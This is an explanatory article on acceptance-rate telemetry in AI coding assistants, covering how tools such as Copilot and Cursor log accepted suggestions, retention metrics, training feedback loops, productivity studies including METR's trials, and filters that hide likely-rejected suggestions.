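# Acceptance-rate feedback loops in AI coding assistants

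## What coding assistants record and how the record feeds back

AI coding assistants write source code for software developers. Many work inside the code editor. As the developer types, the assistant proposes a continuation in grey text after the cursor, which the developer can insert by pressing Tab. This proposal is called a suggestion, or completion. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and the assistant in JetBrains editors all offer completions. A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug, by editing files and running commands, and returns a finished change.

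Both kinds of assistant keep telemetry, a log of what the tool showed and what the user did next. From that log, a company can calculate the acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown, and use it to choose between versions of the product or to train the next model. Developers then react to the changed assistant, and their reactions go into the same log, which creates an acceptance-rate feedback loop. A longer loop forms because accepted code also ends up in public collections that companies use to train later models. Acceptances carry little information relative to their influence on these loops, because developers press Tab based on how the code looks, before running it.

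### How the models learn

Every suggestion comes from a language model, a program that learns to predict what comes next in a text and writes by adding one predicted fragment after another. It stores what it learns in a large set of numerical weights. In pretraining, engineers adjust those weights by having the model predict a huge body of existing text, which for a coding model includes public code. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights further using a smaller set of examples of the model's task, such as a file with a gap and the code that fills it.

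Reinforcement learning does not require worked examples. The model, called the policy, produces an output, and a scoring rule assigns it a number, called the reward. As Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an optimizer then changes the weights in small steps so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The reward can come from running tests, from a second model, or from a user pressing Tab to accept a suggestion.

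GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how Copilot's completion model went through a late round of pretraining on nearly 10 million repositories, then fine-tuning on gap-filling, then reinforcement learning. A repository is a project's files and their change history.

### One suggestion, from keystroke to merge

VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes what happens when a developer types a few characters in the Microsoft code editor and pauses. The Copilot extension checks whether the developer is typing out an earlier suggestion, then whether a stored suggestion fits, then whether a request from the previous keystroke is still running. If none of these helps, it gathers context from the current file, other open files and the wider project, and sends it to the model as a prompt. Copilot may already have logged an event by this point. *Productivity Assessment of Neural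 Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) lists the events that Copilot recorded in its early days. The first is the "opportunity", a moment when a completion might be appropriate according to the plugin's rules, for example because the cursor is not in the middle of a word.

Much of what the model generates never reaches the screen. The extension corrects indentation and syntax and decides whether to show one line or several. It drops the suggestion if the developer has moved on, and some tools also filter out suggestions the developer would probably refuse. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich et al., 2026) reports that, for cloud completion in JetBrains editors, 31% of generations became visible suggestions and developers accepted 31% of those, so roughly one generation in ten went into a file. The tool records each displayed suggestion as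 "shown", and the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that developers accept, so suggestions the tool held back do not lower it.

Pressing Tab logs an acceptance, but tools differ in how they record other responses. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source exercise in training on user feedback, in which the plugin logs a rejection when ten seconds pass without a Tab or when the user makes another edit. JetBrains also treats an ignored suggestion as a negative example, but it keeps a separate cancel rate for the Escape key, mouse clicks and cursor movements, which de Moor and colleagues consider likelier signs of frustration. The ten-second rule doesn't distinguish a developer who spots a bug in the suggestion from one who already knew what to type.

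Acceptance rate has more than one definition. Ziegler and colleagues divide acceptances by suggestions shown and get 27% for Copilot in early 2022. GitHub's dashboard for companies divides an acceptance count by a generation count. The acceptance count includes clicks on the Copy button but not copying with Ctrl+C. According to GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics*, a high rate for inline suggestions "indicates that suggestions are relevant and useful".

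Developers may edit a completion after accepting it, so some measures track retention, meaning how much accepted code is still there after a stated time. Ziegler and colleagues checked each accepted completion after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. They recorded whether it was unchanged or "mostly unchanged", with an edit distance (a count of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements) below 33%. Their persistence rate is the share of accepted completions that pass such a check. A finer measure, accepted and retained characters (ARC), is implemented in VS Code's *Moves ARC telemetry tracking to core*, a change to the editor's published source code. The editor marks the characters that a suggestion inserted, follows every later edit to the file, and reports how many of the original characters remain after 30 seconds and after 2, 5, 10 and 15 minutes. *Smart Paste* (2025) reports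 retention after 30 minutes for a Google tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings. At that point, 58% of the tool's characters were still in the file, compared with 54% for ordinary completion.

Much of the rewriting happens after those windows close. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), a study of some 53,600 developer edits, reports a median of 49.7 minutes between the AI's completion and the final state of the code, and a maximum of 283.5 days. Researchers who study whole codebases cover longer periods. They measure code churn, the code that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding it, and each study sets its own time window. The event log can also provide more detail about the moment of acceptance. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), an experiment with 55 participants, uses dwell time and the rates at which people accept a suggestion and then modify or delete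 it.

JetBrains prefers the ratio of completed code, which is the number of characters from accepted suggestions divided by all characters written. This ratio falls when a tool makes no suggestions and the developer types everything by hand, and it can differ widely from the acceptance rate. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cites a 22% acceptance rate for CodeCompose, Meta's internal assistant, and an 8% share of the company's code.

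Eventually the developer commits the work, which saves a snapshot of it in the repository's history. The developer may then open a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's maintainers review and then merge or close. The hosting site records more of this stage than the editor does. GitHub counts pull requests when they are created, reviewed and merged. The merge rate is the number of merged pull requests divided by either the number that maintainers have decided on or the number opened. These two rates can differ considerably when many requests are still waiting for a decision. A single completion is hard to trace by this stage because it is mixed with other people's edits in the same file.

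### Ten suggestions, two tools

Suppose a developer tries tool A in the morning and tool B in the afternoon. Each session produces 600 characters of code, including both typed and accepted characters. The log contains ten suggestions.

| No. | Tool | Characters | Accepted | Left after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12 | yes | 12 |
| 2 | A | 18 | yes | 18 |
| 3 | A | 9 | yes | 9 |
| 4 | A | 45 | no | – |
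| 5 | A | 21 | yes | 18 |
| 6 | B | 90 | no | – |
| 7 | B | 150 | yes | 66 |
| 8 | B | 110 | no | – |
| 9 | B | 60 | no | – |
| 10 | B | 90 | yes | 84 |

Tool A has an acceptance rate of 4/5, or 80%, and tool B only 2/5, or 40%. But B leads in accepted characters, with 240 against 60, and in retained characters, with 150 against 57. B also has the higher ratio of completed code, at 240/600 = 40% against 60/600 = 10%. A leads again if the company divides retained characters by accepted ones, with 95% against 62.5%, because the developer deleted 90 of the characters that B supplied. The company can't tell from the log which tool helped more. Tool A may have finished words the developer was about to type anyway, and the developer may have spent ten minutes repairing tool B's code.

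Acceptance rate and the amount of code accepted also diverge in real products. Companies compare versions with an A/B test, which gives one group of users the old version and another the new one, then compares their logs. de Moor and colleagues ran such a test with about 3,500 users of the Kotlin programming language, to evaluate a classifier that blocks unpromising requests to the model. Relative to the control group, the acceptance rate rose by 2.7% and the ratio of completed code fell by 2.4%. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) reports a test in which a new model for predicting edits barely changed the acceptance rate, while accepted lines per user rose by 9.6%. A company that tracked only the acceptance rate would have missed the drop in completed code in the first test and the rise in accepted lines in the second.

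Tool A's advantage is also the easiest to manufacture. Short, obvious suggestions are safe to accept, so a team told to raise the acceptance rate can do so by offering more of them. GitHub has said that it optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour a high volume of simple, short suggestions, and added retained characters and other measures to its targets. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. In its usual wording, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The acceptance rate may track usefulness fairly well until a company starts selecting models by it. The selected models then include some that raise the rate without being more useful.

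### The fast loop and the slow loop

In the fast loop, the company collects users' acceptances and rejections, adjusts either the filter or the model's weights, ships the result to the same users and collects again. Cursor runs the fastest documented version. Its completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training the model with a reward for each accepted suggestion and a penalty for each rejected one. Releasing a new version and gathering the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor works this quickly because the method needs on-policy data, produced by the same version of the model that the engineers are updating, so every update makes the previous batch stale.

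GitHub's feedback loop is slower. In 2021, GitHub already listed improving its models with "positive and negative examples" among its uses of Copilot telemetry. It took a larger step in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), which announced that from April 24 of that year the company would train on individual subscribers' interactions unless they opted out, but not on those of business customers. The data can include suggestions that users accepted or modified. By then, GitHub had spent a year testing this with data from Microsoft employees, and the only specific improvement it named was a higher acceptance rate in several languages, so acceptances were used both to train the models and to evaluate them.

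A company can create the fast feedback loop without training on user data. If it trains several candidate models on ordinary code and keeps the one that does best in an A/B test, users' key presses still determine the choice. This selection has a weaker effect than gradient updates every two hours, but in the same direction.

The slow loop passes through published code. A developer accepts a suggestion, commits it and pushes it to a public repository. Months or years later, a company gathers public repositories for pretraining, and the suggestion becomes a training example of how people write code. Amplifying, which tracks the public use of AI developer tools, counted 3.2 million commits to public GitHub repositories signed by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the week ending November 8, 2026.

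The fast loop uses telemetry, which records rejected suggestions, so a company can train against them. The slow loop runs through public repositories, which contain only the code somebody accepted, usually with no record of how carefully anyone reviewed it. The slow loop also connects companies. Code that Cursor's users accept can enter the training data of Copilot or Claude, and no single company can prevent this by fixing its own reward. The fast loop also affects the slow one, because the suggestions that reach a repository are ones that a tuned filter or model showed to a developer.

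### From a line to a whole change

Acceptance is hard to record for agents because they can write straight into the developer's files, so there may be no grey text or Tab press to count. GitHub leaves agent edits out of its suggestion-based measures. Instead, it reports the lines that agents add and delete, how many pull requests its cloud agent opens, and how many of those are merged.

Anthropic's dashboard for Claude Code records the accept rate for individual edits and the number of accepted lines, which in the 2025 version did not subtract lines deleted later. The dashboard has since shifted toward measuring merged work. According to Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, the company matches the agent's session logs with commits and pull requests on GitHub, and counts a merged pull request as assisted if it contains at least one line written with the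 agent. Amplifying reports a 91.4% merge rate for Claude Code in public repositories, with 9.7 million of 10.6 million pull requests merged over eight weeks. That is far higher than the 27% or 31% acceptance rates of the completion era, but it measures merged pull requests rather than accepted suggestions.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe training Cursor's agent, Composer, on user responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In their A/B test, the rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the codebase rose 2.28%, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13%. Most feedback still arrives within an hour of an edit. They expect feedback to become rarer but "crisper" as tasks grow longer, since users will be judging a complete outcome. This is a reasonable expectation, because a person reviewing a finished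 change can at least run it. But the verdict on a pull request gives only one bit of feedback on perhaps hundreds of lines, so a careless line inside a useful change gets the same mark as the lines around it.

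## Does acceptance track productivity?

Software companies settled on the acceptance rate partly because testing a completion model on stored code works badly. An engineer can delete a few lines from a file, have the model fill the gap and compare the result with the original, but most gaps have many acceptable fillings. Scores from such tests also predict performance in real use poorly. Ziegler and colleagues cite a Microsoft tool for recommending method names whose top five recommendations included the right name 90% of the time in offline tests but only 70% with real users. The acceptance rate is based on what users do while working, and the editor can easily log each time they press Tab to accept a suggestion.

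GitHub also had evidence linking acceptance rate to productivity. It sorted Copilot users by how useful they found the tool, and those who reported the biggest productivity gains had a much higher acceptance rate (GitHub's *Research*, 2022). Later evaluations assumed this link. An analysis of Copilot's adoption at the consultancy Accenture defined success as a developer accepting a suggestion (GitHub's *Research*, 2024). *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) assessed a rollout to more than 400 developers by acceptance (33% of suggestions, 20% of lines) and satisfaction (72%).

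This practice conflates three claims about developers who accept more suggestions. They may be more satisfied with the tool, which is the claim GitHub's evidence concerns. They may also produce more output, such as finished tasks. And their output may be more valuable to the people who use or pay for the software.

### GitHub's survey of Copilot users

In early 2022, Ziegler and colleagues, all GitHub employees, emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview version. They matched 2,047 responses, about 12% of the emails, with four weeks of telemetry. Respondents rated 12 statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and others dealt with frustration, concentration, learning and speed. The researchers used the average rating as a score for perceived productivity.

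The researchers then calculated the correlation between each telemetry measure and this score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. The table shows some of the results, each from nearly 1,800 respondents.

| Telemetry measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions / shown | 0.24 |
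| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds / shown | 0.23 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes / shown | 0.22 |
| Accepted suggestions per active hour | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes / shown | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters per active hour | 0.16 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds / accepted | 0.07 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes / accepted | 0.00 |

The acceptance rate ranked first, but its correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the score (0.24 squared). De Moor and colleagues nevertheless cite the survey as showing that acceptance "strongly correlates" with perceived productivity.

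Every retention measure correlated less strongly than acceptance rate with how productive users felt, though sometimes by only a hundredth. The measures that came close all divide by suggestions shown, so they contain the acceptance rate, because the share of shown suggestions that survive equals the share accepted multiplied by the share of accepted suggestions that survive. Dividing by accepted suggestions instead isolates survival, and leaves almost no correlation between whether accepted code lasted ten minutes and how productive its user felt.

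Ziegler and colleagues explain this by arguing that a rough suggestion can be a useful template, worth more than a perfect but obvious line. Another explanation is that developers credit Copilot when the code appears but don't blame it for later repairs. The researchers partly anticipate this, since they expect users to soon see an accepted completion as just part of the code and stop attributing changes in it to Copilot. The survey answers would be the same under either explanation, but acceptance would be a good target under the first and a misleading one under the second.

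The team cautioned that perceived productivity may differ from actual productivity. They cited an earlier 25-participant experiment in which Copilot had no measurable effect on completion time, even though participants liked it. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2024) later published a journal version, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, and neither version's title includes the word "perceived".

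### Why a correlation across users is not enough

Comparing developers with different jobs doesn't show how changing the tool would affect one developer's output. Suppose Ana builds routine web forms, accepts 40% of suggestions and finishes ten tasks a week, while Ben maintains a compiler, accepts 20% and finishes four. Between these two developers, output rises with acceptance. If the company then hides the suggestions that Ben would probably refuse, his acceptance rate climbs to 40%, but he still has the same compiler to maintain and still finishes four tasks a week.

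Attitudes can also produce a correlation between acceptance and reported productivity. A developer who likes Copilot may accept more suggestions and rate it higher in a survey, even if it saves no time. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a faulty Tab key that accidentally accepts 80% of suggestions, which would not make the developer more productive.

In their telemetry, acceptance was higher in JavaScript and Python than in some other languages, and language accounted for 17% of the variation in perceived productivity that the acceptance rate could explain. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. This difference depended mostly on who was coding and whether they were keeping to their routine, rather than on the weekend itself. People who usually coded on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they worked on a Saturday.

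An A/B test with randomly assigned users can avoid these problems if it measures output as well as acceptance. Besides their large Kotlin test, de Moor and colleagues ran smaller tests of a filter that hid some suggestions after the model had generated them. Acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48% in three programming languages, while the ratio of completed code fell by 10% to 14%. The falls were not statistically significant, as each group had at most 151 users, and this ratio does not measure finished work.

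### Three experiments that counted finished work

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot before their colleagues. Two of the six researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. All three experiments tested the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, which offered only completions.

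| Company | Experiment | Developers | Effect on weekly pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | July–Dec 2023 | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | Sept–Oct 2023 | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | | 4,867 in the final analysis | +26.1% | 10.3 |

Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails raised this to 42.5%. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem of Ana and Ben, because keen or busy developers might be more likely to sign up. The researchers instead compared everyone who received an offer with everyone who did not. To allow for partial take-up, they divided the difference in output by the difference in the two groups' shares of Copilot users. If the group with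 the offer completed 10% more pull requests and its share of Copilot users was 40 percentage points higher, the effect per user would be 10%/0.4, or 25%. The estimate applies to people who adopt the tool because their company offers it.

The standard error on the combined figure implies a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%, so a gain is likely but its size is very uncertain. Of the individual results, only Microsoft's is statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture abandoned another experiment when layoffs affected 42% of the participants. That experiment's rough estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

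The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, developers ran 92% more builds, which turn source code into a working program, but the build success rate fell by 17%. Some developers may have been accepting suggestions and building the project to see whether they worked.

These experiments support the claim that access to Copilot increased output, at least as measured in pull requests. They do not show that accepting more suggestions raises output, because the companies logged acceptances but randomized only access to Copilot. Pull requests can also vary in size, since a developer can split one change into two, though Cui and colleagues argue that company norms keep their size fairly stable. A stricter test would define the tasks before deciding who may use AI.

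### Feeling faster while working slower

METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, ran such a test between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The developers recorded how long each of the 246 tasks took, including changes after review. When using AI, they mostly worked in the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

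Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% saving, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were reasonable judges of their tasks. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times, both with and without AI.

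Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking output. Some said that working with AI took less effort. This may help explain why they felt faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

Developers accepted under 44% of what Cursor generated. This rate isn't directly comparable with Copilot's 27% in 2022, because most of the work went through chat and agents rather than inline suggestions. A company looking only at that rate would have had no reason to suspect a slowdown. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all of the code. Counting lines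 would have wrongly suggested a speedup, because developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour on the tasks where they could use AI.

The trial therefore shows that satisfaction and speed can move in opposite directions, even among experts who log their own hours. It is much weaker evidence about the average programmer, because these developers knew their code unusually well and AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task. The same tools might have saved time for someone starting a small project or working in an unfamiliar codebase.

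### The picture in 2026

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat its experiment. By then, coding agents had improved a great deal, and developers were increasingly using ones such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The new study covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original. For those ten, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

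METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the pay also fell from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One participant said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Time was also harder to track because developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

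*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If those forecasts are informative, holding back the most promising tasks would have lowered the measured benefit, as METR suspects. But a strong wish to keep using AI is evidence of satisfaction, and participants in the first trial were satisfied while working more slowly. METR thinks developers were probably getting more of a speedup in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data cannot establish how much more.

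Evidence from code repositories points to larger changes in output. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public repository where OpenAI's engineers develop Codex, its coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged an estimated 24 hours' worth of work or more. The estimates measure the labour needed to reproduce a change, which may cost more than anyone would have paid for the change.

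*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the broadest comparison of old and new tools. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft telemetry for more than 100,000 developers, and compares people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Commits rose by 40% with completion tools such as the original Copilot. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, and 180% with agents that work alone, such as Codex running remotely.

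The study was not randomized, so developers may have adopted an agent just as they started an ambitious project, which would make the agent look more effective than it is. The researchers reduced this risk by matching developers on 12 weeks of earlier activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Their estimate for completion tools also broadly agrees with the results of Cui and colleagues. The direction of the effect is therefore credible, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

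### From more code to more value

The gains in Demirer and colleagues' study shrink as code gets closer to a finished product. For developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool, lines of code rose to 17.3 times the earlier level, commits to 2.8 times and pull requests to 2.5 times. Releases, the packaged versions users can install, rose to only 1.3 times. Acceptance happens at the start of this process, where the increase is largest and is the weakest guide to how much gets released.

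Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with an economic model in which each stage needs both code from the stage before and human effort, such as review. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which means not very easily. If incoming code increases by a factor A while human effort stays fixed, the stage's output increases by a factor of

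[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when incoming code rises by 1%. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ were 0.5, for example, doubling the code would raise the stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. Faster code generation soon stops helping unless people can also review and release code faster.

The number of releases is still a measure of output, because software can be released and never used. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at use in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four marketplaces. A growing share failed to attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time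 to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the value.

Gains across all developers can differ from gains among adopters. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in 30 million commits by some 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. Experienced developers seemed to get the benefit, whereas Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced ones. Output counts also leave out problems that appear in company telemetry. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), individual gains persisted in data on 22,000 developers from the analytics firm Faros AI, but review time,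 bugs and incidents grew several times faster.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. One possible reason is that AI makes minor jobs quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher may spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though they don't need it very much.

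Even the lower figures may be too high. Few of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

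## Filters that decide which suggestions to show

The acceptance rate is a weak guide to the value of finished work, but a low rate does show that an assistant keeps offering code people don't want. Each rejected suggestion interrupts the developer and wastes a run of the model. The oldest and simplest use of acceptance data is a filter that reduces this waste. The company trains a classifier, a small model that sorts cases into categories, to predict whether the developer will accept a suggestion. The tool then hides suggestions that the classifier rates as unlikely to be accepted, without any change to the language model itself.

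### The filter inside Copilot

Parth Thakkar's *copilot internals* describes a filter that Thakkar found in 2022 by reverse-engineering the Copilot extension for VS Code. Before contacting the language model, the extension calculated a "contextual filter score" from 11 features, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor and the developer's response to the previous suggestion. If the score was below a default threshold of 15%, the extension sent no request and showed no suggestion. Thakkar saw no such check in the separate panel where developers could ask for suggestions.

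The score came from logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The weights came with the extension, so Thakkar could read them. An opening parenthesis before the cursor added 0.93 to the total, while a closing one, which often ends a finished expression, subtracted 1.00. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists all 11 features. The response to the previous suggestion has a weight of 0.997, the largest for any feature that is a single number. If 1 stands for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, this weight multiplies the odds by about 2.7 after an acceptance. A moment that scores 15% after a rejection would score 32% after an acceptance, so accepting one suggestion could change whether the developer saw the next.

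The weights do not show what GitHub trained the filter to predict. Jackson and colleagues guess that it was acceptance, which is consistent with GitHub's own account. GitHub (2023) describes a "lightweight client-side model" whose inputs include whether the developer accepted the last suggestion, and credits it with 4.5% fewer unwanted suggestions and a higher acceptance rate. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* announced a later filter that used more of the developer's context and habits, and reported a 6% relative rise in acceptance. GitHub judged both filters by much the same behaviour that they presumably predict. The steps that VS Code listed in 2025 do not include an acceptance filter, but GitHub may still use one.

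A filter of this kind may not work in another tool. De Moor and colleagues (2024) retrained a Copilot-style filter on data from their own completion plugin and tested it, along with several others, on 34 developers for two weeks. It blocked 29% of requests, yet developers accepted only 0.62% of completions, compared with 1.42% without a filter. The best alternative, which also used the surrounding code, blocked 34% of requests and roughly matched the unfiltered rate, at 1.44%. The comparison is rough because developers accepted so few completions, but it shows that a filter can hide the wrong suggestions.

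### When a suggestion is worth its cost

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out where the threshold should lie by counting the developer's time. A developer who sees a suggestion first spends time verifying it. With probability p, the developer accepts it and may then spend time editing it. Otherwise, the developer rejects it and writes the code by hand. Latency, the wait while the model generates the suggestion, adds to the cost if the developer is waiting for it. The expected total is:

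Time with the suggestion = verification + latency + p × editing + (1 − p) × writing

Without the suggestion, the developer only has the writing time. The difference is the time saved:

Time saved = p × (writing − editing) − verification − latency

The tool should show the suggestion if this number is positive, which means that p must exceed a break-even probability, P*:

P* = (verification + latency) / (writing after rejection − editing after acceptance)

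Suppose a suggestion takes 5 seconds to verify and 1 second to arrive. The developer would need 40 seconds to write the code, or 10 seconds to edit the suggestion after accepting it. P* is then 6/30, or 20%. A suggestion with a 25% chance of acceptance saves 1.5 seconds on average, so the tool should show it.

Suppose that accepted code of this kind needs, on average, another 10 seconds of repair when a test fails the next day. Editing time rises to 20 seconds and P* to 6/20, or 30%. On average, the same suggestion now takes the developer one second more than it saves, but a filter with the old threshold would still show it. The telemetry does not include repair time. Each entry in the logs that Mozannar and colleagues used contains a timestamp, the prompt, the suggestion and one of three events: shown, accepted or rejected. Retention checks would show whether the code survived, but not how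 long anyone spent fixing it.

The formula also assumes that a rejected suggestion has no benefit. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the longer version of the paper, includes a more general formula without this assumption. If a wrong suggestion reminds the developer of a function's name and cuts the writing time from 40 seconds to 37, P* in the original example falls from 20% to 11%. Unrecorded hints like this lower the right threshold while unrecorded repairs raise it, and an engineer with only the acceptance log can't tell which effect is larger.

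Mozannar and colleagues could not calculate P* in practice. Their best model of verification time explained only 13% of its variation, and they expected editing and writing times to be harder to predict. They instead predicted acceptance and set their thresholds to limit how often the filter hides a suggestion the developer would have accepted. By that standard, the filter is right to show a function with a subtle security flaw if nine out of ten developers would accept it.

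### Deciding before and after generation

A prediction of whether a programmer will accept a suggestion is more accurate when it can use the suggestion itself, but the company must first pay to generate it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore use two models. At each pause in typing, the first model estimates the chance of acceptance from the code and the recent session. If the estimate is close enough to 0 or 1, the tool decides immediately whether to show a suggestion. For example, it can avoid generating another suggestion for someone who has just rejected 30 in a row. Otherwise, the tool generates the suggestion and a second model makes a new estimate, using extra features such as the suggestion's length and the language model's confidence in it.

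The researchers trained and tested the models on two weeks of logs from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, all coding in Python. Copilot had shown these users 168,807 suggestions, and they had accepted about a fifth. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion at random, the second model scored the accepted one higher 78% of the time. Without information about the suggestion, the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When predicting whether a user would accept a suggestion, the second model was right 81.1% of the time, while always predicting a rejection would have been right 78.9% of the time. This small gap understates the filter's usefulness, because the filter only has to act on the clearest cases.

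In one setting, the system hid 25.3% of suggestions, and developers had rejected 94.7% of those. It avoided generating 12.9% of the suggestions. Out of 1,000 suggestions, the system would hide 253, including about 13 that the developer would have accepted. Developers accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data, so acceptances would fall from 225 to about 212, while the acceptance rate would rise to about 28%. Mozannar and colleagues report a slightly larger rise, of 7.2 percentage points, because their formula undercounts the lost acceptances.

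This test used old logs, so no developer worked with the filter. Hiding suggestions in a live product also changes what people do next. When JetBrains blocked around 20% of requests, completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to users changing how they worked and creating more occasions for a completion. Mozannar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law as a caution about their own measure and say that only a user study could show whether the filter makes programmers more productive. They also found that choosing among suggestions by predicted acceptance can favour short fragments. They report that GitHub built a minimal version of their method into Copilot after they presented early versions of the work to the company.

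### A rejection may have little to do with the code

The logs do not record what the developer was doing when a suggestion appeared. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to review their sessions and label their mental state at each point with one of 12 options. The researchers used these labels to predict the programmers' responses to 1,096 suggestions, testing each model on a programmer left out of its training data. Adding the labels raised accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%.

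Hindsight may have inflated this gain, since the programmers chose their labels after they had accepted or rejected the suggestions. But a difference of 22 percentage points is large and suggests that acceptance depends on the developer's situation as well as the suggestion. A developer looking for the next step may press Tab to accept a correct line, while one reading documentation may ignore it. The log records the ignored line as a rejection, so a model trained on the log learns that a correct line was unwelcome.

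Evidence from other companies and tools supports this. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. The most informative features in its model included the editor version and the share of earlier suggestions the developer had accepted. The editor version is partly a proxy for the language model version, but the share of accepted suggestions describes the developer.

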